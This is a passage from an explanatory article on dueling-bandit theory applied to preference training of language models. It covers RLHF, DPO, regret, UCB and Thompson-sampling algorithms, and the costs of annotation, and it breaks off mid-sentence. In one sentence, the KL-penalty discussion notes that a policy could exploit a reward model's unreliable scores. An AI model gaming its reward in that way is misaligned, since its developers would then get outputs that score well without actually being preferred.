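# Dueling-bandit exploration for aligning large language models

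## What is a dueling bandit, and how is preference training an example of one?

A dueling bandit is a learning problem in which a program repeatedly picks two options, finds out only which one won, and has to work out from these results which option is best. Computer scientists first posed it in 2009, for search engines. Training large language models on human preferences has since presented a problem of the same form. After a model has learned to predict text, a rater compares two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and further training makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. Dueling-bandit theory is about how to choose the comparisons so that fewer are needed.

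The question matters because comparisons cost money, though estimates of how much vary widely. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per comparison by dividing the crowdworker pay of a 2022 project by the number of samples it produced. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large effort to curate preference data, gives 10 to 70 cents per pair and between ten seconds and five minutes of an annotator's time; a team of fewer than twenty needed about nine months. Wages are only part of the cost. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a contract of about $500,000 over six weeks as a small one and warns buyers that they will probably throw out a good share of the early batches. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) expects cost to be an even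 bigger problem in medicine, science or safety, where raters have to be experts.

A cheaper alternative to human raters is to have another language model judge the responses, which Banerjee and colleagues price at one or two cents per comparison. In their tests on three open models of seven to eight billion parameters, these simulated raters produced most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars, after which more data did little. On general helpfulness, human comparisons caught up only at 13,000 dollars, or 10,000 comparisons, where they overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarisation they never caught up. The human comparisons came from existing datasets, not from a learner that chose what to ask, so these results don't show how much more the same budget could have achieved with better-chosen questions.

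### Learning from comparisons in three steps

Training a language model to produce responses that raters prefer is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that has already learned from example responses. A language model can be seen as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The starting model is the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard RLHF pipeline.

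The developer first collects comparisons. The reference policy generates two responses to each prompt, and a rater picks the winner $y_w$ over the loser $y_l$. Developers ask raters to choose between answers rather than write an ideal one because judging is easier than writing. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

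Next, the developer fits a *reward model*, a network that gives each prompt and response a score $r(x, y)$. To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how raters choose, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that the rater picks $y$ over $y'$. If two responses have equal rewards, each is picked half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Because the prediction depends only on the difference, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, so comparisons can never reveal an absolute score. The formula also treats all disagreement between raters as chance, and raters disagree often.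 *Human or Synthetic?* reports that when two of its authors judged the same 50 pairs, they agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs and only 60% of the summaries.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices the raters actually made come out as likely as possible. This amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

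where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the collected comparisons. If the model gave the eventual winner a 50% chance, the comparison contributes 0.69 to the loss; at 99% it contributes 0.01, and the answer hardly moves the model.

In the last step the policy learns to produce responses with high scores, but not at any price:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

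The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on responses from the reference policy, so its scores for very different text are guesses that a policy could exploit. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

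Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can skip the separate reward model. For any reward function, the policy that solves the maximisation above is known exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

It is the reference policy with each response weighted up or down by its reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would take a sum over every possible response. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

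$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one, and the update is larger the more confidently the policy had ranked the pair in the wrong order. DPO made preference training much simpler, but it doesn't determine where the comparisons come from. Rafailov and colleagues noted that a dueling bandit learner receives preferences as it goes along, while language models typically learn from a batch collected beforehand.

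### From search rankings to prompts

In an ordinary bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", a learner chooses one of several options in each round and sees a numerical reward. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, replaces that reward with a duel, in which the learner compares two options and sees only which one wins. For example, a search engine may have to pick the best of $K$ ranking methods for a new customer. It can't put a number on how satisfied a user is with a page of results, but it can mix the results of two methods into one page and count the clicks on each method's links.

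A companion paper, *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009), explained why old usage logs are a poor substitute. A learner that works from logs could not choose which results users saw, and users tend to click the top result whether or not it is relevant. A dataset of comparisons between an earlier language model's responses also has the first of these weaknesses.

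The search-engine version had no way to let the best option vary from case to case. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added one. In each round the learner first sees a *context*, such as a description of the user or the query, then picks two *actions* and observes which one wins. It is looking for a *policy*, a rule that turns contexts into actions, rather than a single best action. Mehta and colleagues put preference training into this form in 2023, and *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used it as a common frame for most existing methods. In round $t$ a prompt $x_t$ arrives, the learner picks responses $y_t$ and $y_t'$, and the rater prefers the first with an unknown probability $P(y_t \succ y_t' \mid x_t)$.

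| Contextual dueling bandit | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Query and user | Prompt |
| Action | Ranking of results | Response |
| Environment | User who clicks | Rater |
| Outcome of a duel | Whose links attract the clicks | Which response the rater picks |

Each response counts as one action, however long it is, and the earlier turns of a conversation count as part of the prompt. In Liu and colleagues' version, the learner is given the prompts and chooses only the responses, while Mehta and colleagues let it choose the prompts too.

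In theory, preference training fits the dueling-bandit framework well, but it involves far more options. A search engine might compare ten ranking methods, while the possible responses to a prompt are all the texts that the model could write. Some methods that work with few options fail at this scale. Mehta and colleagues, for instance, begin with an algorithm that compares a promising action with one drawn uniformly at random. They have to give up the uniform sampling for language models, because a random string of tokens is gibberish and beating it is uninformative. In practice, the candidates have to come from a language model, which limits the responses that the learner can compare.

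The KL penalty is another addition to the classical problem, where the learner only wants the best action. Theorists have since included it in the bandit problem itself. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) treats RLHF as a contextual bandit with a penalty from a broad family of divergences.

### How much a bad pair costs

The classical measure of a bandit algorithm is its *regret*: the total shortfall of the options it chose, compared with always choosing the best one. For language models there are two ways to write the shortfall in a single round, and Liu and colleagues use both. Let $y^*$ be the best response to the prompt. The preference regret asks how often the best response would have beaten the two on show:

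$$R_t^{\text{pref}} = P(y^* \succ y_t \mid x_t) + P(y^* \succ y_t' \mid x_t) - 1$$

The reward regret measures how far their average reward falls short:

$$R_t^{\text{reward}} = r(x_t, y^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x_t, y_t) + r(x_t, y_t')\big)$$

Suppose the best response has a true reward of 2 and the learner shows two responses with rewards of 1 and 0. The reward regret is $2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = 1.5$. The best response beats the first with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and the second with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, so the preference regret is $0.73 + 0.88 - 1 \approx 0.61$. Both measures are zero when both responses shown are as good as the best.

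Reward regret and preference regret are not interchangeable. If all three rewards are multiplied by ten, the reward regret rises to 15, while the preference regret only approaches its maximum of 1. A guarantee on one therefore implies little about the other unless the rewards are bounded. The names also vary between sources, so comparing bounds from different papers requires checking their definitions. What Yue and colleagues call strong regret is the sum of the two margins by which the best option would win, 0.23 and 0.38 in the example, and so equals the preference regret of 0.61. Their weak regret counts only the better of the two options, which gives 0.23. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, uses "strong regret" for the larger margin alone, 0.38.

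Both formulas also assume that a best response exists. Dueling-bandit theory calls an option that beats every other option more than half the time a *Condorcet winner*, and raters' preferences may not produce one. The Stanford slides illustrate this with three groups of pizza eaters. The first ranks pepperoni over mushroom over Hawaiian, the second ranks mushroom over Hawaiian over pepperoni, and the third ranks Hawaiian over pepperoni over mushroom. If the groups are the same size, pepperoni beats mushroom, mushroom beats Hawaiian, and Hawaiian beats pepperoni, each by two votes to one. The combined preferences form a cycle with no Condorcet winner, even though each eater's ranking is consistent. This can also happen when many annotators label one dataset.

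Dudík and colleagues proposed looking instead for a *von Neumann winner*, a way of choosing at random that wins at least half the time against every option. In the pizza example, this means picking each topping a third of the time. Such a winner always exists, by a classical theorem on two-player games, and if there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the von Neumann winner. With contexts, the von Neumann winner is a random mixture of policies that beats or ties every other policy on average.

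Most work on language models gives up this generality by assuming the Bradley-Terry model, as Liu and colleagues do. The model gives each response a single reward, so preferences cannot be cyclic, and the von Neumann winner becomes the policy with the highest expected reward. If the assumption is wrong, more data will not fix it. For example, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pizza votes, with each pairing equally common, would give all three toppings the same reward and predict an even split in duels that actually go two to one. Lambert also lists reasons to doubt that preferences are stable at all: they drift while people are labelling, they depend on how the question is framed, and in complicated cases they can be intransitive even for one person.

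### A live product and a paid annotator

Once Yue and colleagues' learner has selected an option as the best, it compares that option with itself in every later round. This incurs zero regret if the choice is correct, but it yields no information. Whether that tradeoff is sensible depends on who sees the responses.

In a live product the raters are the users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers side by side and asks which is better, and a user who gets two poor answers has been badly served, however much the developer learned. The relevant quantity is cumulative regret, the sum of $R_t$ over all rounds, and the learner has to explore without letting the quality of what it shows slip. (Lambert notes that developers do not always train on such choices; some use them only to evaluate models.)

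A paid annotator gets the same fee for reading bad answers as for good ones, so only the final model counts, and the aim is to make it good with as few comparisons as possible. The bandit literature calls this *best-arm identification*, where an arm is an option. The pair with rewards 1 and 0 from the example has a regret of 1.5 in the product. With an annotator, it costs no more than any other pair, and it may have been worth paying for if the learner could not predict which of the two was better. In 2015, Dudík and colleagues had already distinguished a learner that explores for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to a choice from one that is judged on every round.

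How to grade the final model is a separate choice. Liu and colleagues use its average reward over prompts, while Mehta and colleagues judge it on the prompt where it falls furthest short of the best response. The second test is stricter because a model could fail it on one rare prompt despite doing well on all the others.

Liu and colleagues object that earlier work confused the two goals, because its experiments graded performance as in best-arm identification but chose pairs by double Thompson sampling, a rule designed to minimize cumulative regret. The objection seems fair in theory, but only experiments can show whether the mismatch makes results much worse.

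### Who chooses the pair, and when

The simplest way to get two responses is to sample the current policy twice. This is *passive exploration*, which doesn't select pairs for what the model could learn from the rater's choice. Often the model learns nothing, since two samples from it can be nearly the same. Lambert reproduces a pair ChatGPT showed him in which the answers were so similar in content that he could have chosen either.

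*Active exploration* means choosing the responses, or the prompts, so that the answer is informative. Double Thompson sampling is one rule for doing this, and the optimistic rules known as upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods are another family. A formula in the Stanford slides gives a rough idea of the possible gain for a simple reward model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A question whose answer the model predicts with probability $p$ adds to the precision of the estimated weights in proportion to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%, so for the same features, the first question adds about 25 times as much precision as the second.

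However, a model may predict that two responses are equally likely to be preferred either because it has too little data to tell which is better or because it has enough data to predict that raters are split. More comparisons reduce only the first kind of uncertainty, called *epistemic uncertainty*. A learner that cannot distinguish the two may waste comparisons on pairs that raters will remain split on.

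Collection methods also differ in timing. In *offline* collection, all comparisons come from the reference policy and are collected before training begins. This works only if the data have good *coverage*, meaning that the reference policy gives reasonable probability to the responses a good policy would write. Otherwise raters see few or none of those responses, and the reward model must extrapolate to score them. *Iterative* collection reduces this problem by repeating the cycle a few times with large batches, each from the latest policy; Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. In fully *online* collection, the policy learns from each comparison, or each small batch, before it produces the next pair.

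The two choices are independent. Liu and colleagues describe one method, by Guo and colleagues, that is fully online but passive, and several that pick pairs actively but never update the language model, so all the candidates come from the same fixed policy. They argue that a learner must be both online and active to use few comparisons, and they built a system called SEA to show it.

In the bandit setting, each answer arrives before the next question is asked, which corresponds to fully online training. Human annotation doesn't currently work that way. According to Lambert, vendors deliver in weekly batches and book their workforce weeks ahead. Simulated raters have no such schedule, and they are useful for studying active selection. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, compares several rules for choosing response pairs and uses a large language model as the judge to make the comparison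 affordable and repeatable.

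## What do the classical dueling-bandit algorithms do, and what is proved about them?

The first dueling-bandit algorithms chose from a short, fixed list of options, such as competing search rankers, and kept a table of which option had beaten which. Later versions replaced the table with features describing each option, and then with a neural network that scores each option. These changes brought the algorithms closer to the language-model setting, but the theorems about the later versions rely on stronger assumptions.

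The theorems bound the regret after $T$ rounds. $O(\log T)$ means regret grows no faster than some constant times $\log T$, and a tilde, as in $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$, means the formula omits logarithmic factors. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles $\log T$ and multiplies $\sqrt T$ by about 32. With either bound, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the learner chooses well nearly all the time. But the constant can be so large that the bound is useless at any realistic scale, as it is in some of the examples below.

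### Relative UCB

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, built their algorithm on optimism. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times option $i$ has beaten option $j$. In round $t$ the learner computes an upper bound on the probability that $i$ beats $j$, for every $i$ and $j$:

$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}}}$$

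The first term is the share of the two options' duels that $i$ has won. The second is an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as the two options duel more often and grows slowly while they don't. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. For two options that have never dueled, the learner sets the bound to 2, higher than almost any tested pair can reach.

The learner then picks a champion at random from the options that could still be the best, which are those whose upper bound on the chance of winning is at least one half against every rival. As the challenger, it picks the option with the highest upper bound on its chance of beating the champion. The champion can also be picked as its own challenger, with its bound fixed at one half.

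Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, and 40 duels so far, so that $\ln t$ is about 3.7. With $\alpha = 0.51$, the value Zoghi and colleagues used in their experiments, the table looks like this:

| Pair | Wins so far | Bonus | Upper bound for the first | Upper bound for the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12 to 8 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| A against C | 3 to 1 | 0.69 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
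| B against C | 10 to 6 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

All six upper bounds exceed one half, so each option could be champion. If the random choice falls on A, C becomes the challenger because its upper bound against A is 0.94, compared with 0.71 for B and 0.5 for A itself. C has a worse record against A than B does, but C and A have dueled only four times, too few to rule out that C is better than A. If the choice falls on B or C, A becomes the challenger, so every possible duel in this round involves A, the current leader.

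A can duel itself only after the upper bounds of both rivals drop below one half. If A kept winning 60% of its duels with B and 75% of those with C, meeting this condition by round 1,000 would take 353 duels with B and 57 with C. B needs more duels because the number required grows with the inverse square of the margin, and B's win rate is 10 percentage points below one half while C's is 25 points below. Since the bonus keeps growing with $\ln t$, the learner never rules out a rival permanently. It duels each one again at longer and longer intervals, and these repeated duels produce the logarithm in the regret bound.

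Zoghi and colleagues proved that the regret stays below a constant plus a term in $\ln t$ for each pair of options. They measure regret as the average of the best option's margins over the two options being compared, which is half the preference regret defined earlier. The theorem requires a Condorcet winner but allows the other options to beat each other in cycles, whereas Yue and colleagues' earlier algorithm needed a complete ranking in which every option beats all those below it. When Zoghi and colleagues drew random subsets from a set of 64 real search rankers, more than 97% of the subsets of any given size had a Condorcet winner, while the chance of a complete ranking fell quickly as the subsets grew.

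The fixed part of the bound is the regret the learner may run up before its upper bounds become reliable. With probability $1-\delta$, they are reliable after this many rounds:

$$\left(\frac{K^2}{\delta}\cdot\Big(2+\frac{1}{2\alpha-1}\Big)\right)^{1/(2\alpha-1)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of options. For three options and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives 540 rounds at $\alpha = 1$, but a number with 199 digits at $\alpha = 0.51$, the setting used in the experiments. The theorem formally covers this setting, but it guarantees nothing about the 4.5 million rounds that Zoghi and colleagues ran. The evidence that Relative UCB works well at this setting therefore comes from those experiments, which used simulated clicks and 16, 32 and 64 rankers. Relative UCB accumulated one-fifth to one-tenth as much regret as the best earlier algorithm.

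The bounds also differ in how they grow with $K$. The bound in the 2013 paper has a term for every pair of options, or about $K^2/2$ terms. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) reports an $O(K \log T)$ bound for the 2014 version of Relative UCB and cites a proof that no algorithm can improve on this order. Even the best algorithm of this kind therefore incurs regret separately for each option it has to rule out.

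### Double Thompson sampling

*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) replaced most of the optimism with random draws. In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the learner represents its beliefs about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution. It draws one value from that distribution and acts as if the value were true. An option that is probably bad but still uncertain will occasionally get a favourable draw, and the learner will then try it.

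In a dueling bandit, the learner does not know the probability $p_{ij}$ that option $i$ beats option $j$. If it initially treats every value of $p_{ij}$ as equally likely, then after $i$ has beaten $j$ $w_{ij}$ times and lost $w_{ji}$ times, its distribution for $p_{ij}$ is $\text{Beta}(w_{ij}+1,\, w_{ji}+1)$. For the chance that C beats A in the example, this is $\text{Beta}(2, 4)$, a wide distribution with mean one third.

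A round goes as follows:

1. The learner uses upper bounds like those of Relative UCB to drop options that are very unlikely to be the winner.
2. It draws a value of $p_{ij}$ for every pair. The first candidate is the remaining option that beats the most others according to these draws.
3. It makes fresh draws for the chance that each other option beats the first candidate. The second candidate is the option with the highest draw. The first candidate takes part with a fixed value of one half, and the learner leaves out any option that it is already confident beats the first candidate.
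4. The two candidates meet, and the learner updates the table.

The third step needs fresh draws because reusing the first set would usually make the learner compare an option with itself. The first candidate typically beats all the others in that set, so every rival's value against it would be below one half, and the candidate's own value would be the highest. That comparison would leave the learner's beliefs unchanged. The learner would compare two different options only when no option beat all the others in the draw. With a second, independent set, a rival may come out ahead, which is likely exactly when the learner is still unsure.

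In the example, if A is the first candidate, B's fresh draw is above one half about 19% of the time, and so is C's. B has a better record against A than C does, but C's record is more uncertain, and the two effects happen to cancel. In about 66% of rounds neither draw is above one half, and A is then compared with itself. Relative UCB would not choose that pair at this stage. Comparing A with itself is sensible if the goal is to minimize regret, since A is probably the best option, but it would waste about two in three of a paid annotator's questions.

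The independence of the two sets also makes the proof possible. Once the first candidate is fixed, choosing its opponent resembles an ordinary bandit problem in which each option's reward is its chance of winning, so Wu and Liu could borrow techniques for that problem. The confidence bounds in the first and third steps cover cases where sampling alone would go wrong. In Wu and Liu's example, one option beats every rival 50.1% of the time, and a second loses narrowly to the first but always beats the rest. The second would win more of the simulated contests and could remain the first candidate for a long time, until enough duels with the true winner showed that it loses.

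Wu and Liu proved a regret bound of $O(K^2 \log T)$, assuming that no two options are exactly evenly matched. The bound holds even without a Condorcet winner. An option's *Copeland score* is the share of rivals it beats more than half the time, and regret is how far the chosen options fall short of the highest score. In the pizza example from earlier, each topping beats one other, so all three share the highest score and no duel adds regret. If there are also no ties of a second kind, the bound improves to $O(K \log T + K^2 \log\log T)$ for problems with a Condorcet winner and for most practical problems without one. The $K^2$ term hardly grows with $T$, since $\log\log T$ is only 2.6 when $T$ is a million.

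Near-ties are allowed, but they loosen the bound. A pair's contribution to the bound grows with the inverse square of the distance between its win probability and one half, so a pair that splits 51 to 49 contributes about a hundred times as much as one that splits 60 to 40.

In tests on rankers from a Microsoft search dataset, double Thompson sampling had much lower regret than Relative UCB. When there was no Condorcet winner, a refined version that breaks ties more carefully had less than a tenth of the regret of the UCB-type algorithm built for that case. Wu and Liu add that the first step seldom eliminated anything in practical settings, and that their bounds are probably loose.

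### Options that share features

Both algorithms need the same options to recur. Sixty-four rankers form 2,016 pairs, and each pair can be compared thousands of times. But when a language model receives a new prompt, its possible responses have never been compared. In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) point out that Wu and Liu's algorithm relies on counts of past outcomes, which don't help when the set of options changes from round to round.

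The learner can still carry over what it has learned if the options have features in common. The usual assumption is that each prompt and response has a known vector of $d$ features, $\phi(x, y)$, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights $\theta_*$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between the two feature vectors matters:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(\theta_*^\top z\big), \qquad z = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')$$

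Estimating $\theta_*$ is now a logistic regression on feature differences, and each comparison teaches the learner something about every response that shares those features. The matrix $M_t = \sum_s z_s z_s^\top$, summed over past comparisons, records which directions in feature space the learner has tested. The weights that are still plausible form an ellipsoid around the estimate $\hat\theta_t$, narrow in directions with many comparisons and long in directions with few. For a new pair with feature difference $z$, the uncertainty about the difference in reward is proportional to the width of the ellipsoid in that direction:

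$$\|z\|_{M_t^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^\top M_t^{-1} z}$$

Suppose a response has two features, accuracy and warmth. The learner has seen 100 comparisons in which the responses differed by one unit of accuracy and nothing else, and four in which they differed by one unit of warmth and nothing else. $M_t$ is then a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 4. The estimated weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for warmth, and the learner has already picked response P as the first of the pair. For the second, it picks the response with the highest sum of estimated reward and width against P:

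| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Estimated reward | Width against P | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| R | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

R becomes the opponent despite having the lowest estimated reward, because the value of warmth is still very uncertain. Q has a higher estimate, but it differs from P only in accuracy, which the learner has tested thoroughly. If the estimates stayed the same, eight duels between P and R would reduce the width to 0.29 and R's sum to 0.99. P would then have the highest sum and would face itself.

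*Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) presents CoLSTIM, an algorithm that chooses the second response by this rule, with a constant that scales the width. It chooses the first by adding random noise to each estimated reward, in proportion to the estimate's uncertainty, and taking the highest. A year earlier, Saha proposed a more exploratory rule in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*. As Li and colleagues describe it, her MaxInP algorithm keeps a set of responses that could still be the best and shows the two whose difference is most uncertain. In the example, if all three responses were still in the set, MaxInP would again compare R with one of the others.

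Li and colleagues list a regret of $\tilde O(d\sqrt T)$ for MaxInP and $\tilde O(\sqrt{dT \log K})$ for Sta'D, another of Saha's algorithms, which needs a finite number $K$ of options per round. For CoLSTIM, Bengs and colleagues claim $O(\sqrt{dT}\log T)$, but Li and colleagues list $\tilde O(d\sqrt T)$ and give the smaller dependence on $d$ only for a variant. With $d = 100$ features, the two bounds for CoLSTIM differ by a factor of ten, ignoring logarithmic factors.

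Unlike the logarithmic bounds for a fixed list, these bounds do not depend on the margins between options, so they hold however close the options are, but they grow with $\sqrt T$ rather than $\log T$. They also do not depend on the number of options, or depend only on its logarithm, which is their main attraction for language models. But they grow with the number of features, $d$. Ignoring constants, $d\sqrt T$ is smaller than $T$ only once $T$ exceeds $d^2$, so with 1,000 features the bound is uninformative for the first million comparisons.

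Better algorithms can't remove this obstacle. Li and colleagues proved that if the feature vectors can lie anywhere in a ball, every algorithm has some problem on which its regret is of order $d\sqrt T$. This is compatible with Saha's smaller bound, because filling the ball takes a number of options $K$ of around $2^d$, and the two formulas agree for that $K$. Counting only the better response in each duel doesn't help either. Bengs and colleagues showed that this measure, called weak regret, has a lower bound of the same order as the one known at the time for the average of the two responses.

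The upper bound for CoLSTIM also depends on assumptions that a developer would find hard to check. The reward must be linear in features that the learner already has, and the learner must know how noise in the rater's judgement turns reward differences into choices. Bradley-Terry is one such model, and the theorem also allows others. A further condition, which Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, quote from the paper, is that

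$$\sum_{t=\tau+1}^{T} \lambda_{\min}^{-1/2}(M_t) \le c\sqrt T$$

where $\tau$ is the length of an initial phase of random duels and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $M_t$, a measure of how much the learner knows about the direction it has tested least. The condition holds if this eigenvalue grows in proportion to $t$, which means that the learner must keep gathering evidence in every direction. But a duel between a response and itself has $z = 0$ and adds nothing to $M_t$. The condition therefore restricts the learner's own future choices as well as the problem it faces.

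### Feel-Good Thompson Sampling

The algorithm of Li and colleagues extends the idea of two independent draws to linear rewards. In each round the learner draws two weight vectors, $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$, from its current distribution over $\theta_*$ and shows the best response under each. It doesn't need a width to make the responses differ, since they differ whenever the two vectors give different best responses. Liu and colleagues later used the same scheme for language models.

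The "feel-good" part is a correction to the beliefs. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown for ordinary bandits that Thompson sampling can be too cautious in the worst case, because it doesn't draw optimistic models often enough. The remedy is to give extra weight to models under which high rewards were available in past rounds. In the dueling version, the learner draws the first weight vector with probability proportional to

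$$p_0(\theta)\, \exp\!\left(\sum_{s<t}\Big[\,\eta \log\sigma\big(\theta^\top z_s\big) + \mu \max_{y}\, \theta^\top\big(\phi(x_s,y) - \phi(x_s, y_s')\big)\Big]\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the initial belief, $z_s$ is the winner's features minus the loser's, and $y_s'$ is the response that the other draw selected in round $s$. The first term in the brackets rewards weights that predict the rater's choices. The second rewards weights under which some response would have been much better than $y_s'$. The second weight vector comes from the same formula with the two responses exchanged. Setting $\mu$ to zero gives ordinary Thompson sampling.

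Subtracting the reward of $y_s'$ makes the proof work for duels. Given the history, $\theta^1$ and the response chosen by $\theta^2$ are independent, so Li and colleagues could analyse them separately. They proved an expected regret of $\tilde O(d\sqrt T)$, which matches their lower bound. The theorem assumes a linear reward with absolute value at most $B$, the Bradley-Terry model, a smooth initial belief and exact draws from the formula above. It also assumes that $T$ is known in advance, because $\mu$ depends on $T$.

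The bound contains a factor of $10e^B$, which is about 27 when $B$ is 1 and about 1,500 when $B$ is 5. For five features, 2,500 rounds, $B = 1$ and a uniform initial belief, the full bound is about 59,000, although the regret in such a problem can't exceed 5,000. The theorem describes how regret grows in the long run, but experiments are needed to measure how large it is in the early rounds.

Li and colleagues ran simulations of 2,500 rounds with 5, 10 and 15 features and 32 options, using a numerical method to approximate the draws. Their algorithm had clearly lower regret than MaxInP, CoLSTIM and a simplified form of MaxInP, even though they tuned these baselines. To their surprise, it also performed well without the feel-good term. Like the elimination step in Wu and Liu's algorithm, the term matters for the proof but made little difference in these tests.

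### A neural network in place of the weighted sum

A weighted sum of known features is a poor model of many rewards. Verma and colleagues let the reward be an unknown nonlinear function and estimate it with a fully connected neural network $h(x, y; \theta)$. They train the network on past comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving the weights away from their initial values $\theta_0$.

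Both of their algorithms take the network's favourite as the first response, $y_t = \arg\max_y h(x_t, y; \theta_t)$. The UCB version then picks an opponent by adding a width $s_t(y, y_t)$, scaled by a constant $\nu$:

$$y_t' = \arg\max_{y}\Big[h(x_t, y; \theta_t) + \nu\, s_t(y, y_t)\Big]$$

This is the rule from the table with P, Q and R. In the Thompson version, the learner draws each response's advantage over $y_t$ from a normal distribution whose mean is the difference between the two responses' scores and whose standard deviation is $\nu s_t(y, y_t)$. The response with the largest draw becomes the opponent. Only the second response is chosen using random draws, whereas Wu and Liu, and Li and colleagues, use them for both.

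The width needs features, and a neural network doesn't come with a fixed set. Verma and colleagues use gradients in their place. The gradient $g(x, y; \theta_0)$ has one entry for every weight in the network, which gives the change in the response's score per small change in that weight. A very wide network can fit its data while each weight barely moves. Its output is then almost a linear function of the changes:

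$$h(x, y; \theta) \approx g(x, y; \theta_0)^\top (\theta - \theta_0)$$

This is the linear model with $g$ in place of $\phi$, so the learner can again compute an ellipsoid and its width from the differences between gradients. If two responses have nearly the same gradient, any change in the weights moves their scores by nearly the same amount, so the learner can know the difference between the scores well even if it knows neither score well. If the gradients differ in a direction that past pairs have not tested, the width is large.

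The number of features is now the number of weights, and a bound of $d\sqrt T$ would be worthless. Verma and colleagues replace $d$ with an *effective dimension*:

$$\tilde d = \log\det\!\left(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda}\, H' + I\right)$$

$H'$ is the counterpart of $M_t$ for every pair the learner could have chosen in all $T$ rounds. It is computed from gradient differences and divided by the network's width. The constant $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward differences. Each eigenvalue $e$ of $\frac{\kappa}{\lambda}H'$ adds $\log(1+e)$ to $\tilde d$. A direction in which the pairs differ a lot, with an eigenvalue of 99, adds 4.6, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.01 adds 0.01. A network with millions of weights can therefore have a small effective dimension if the pairs differ in only a few ways.

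For both algorithms the regret is

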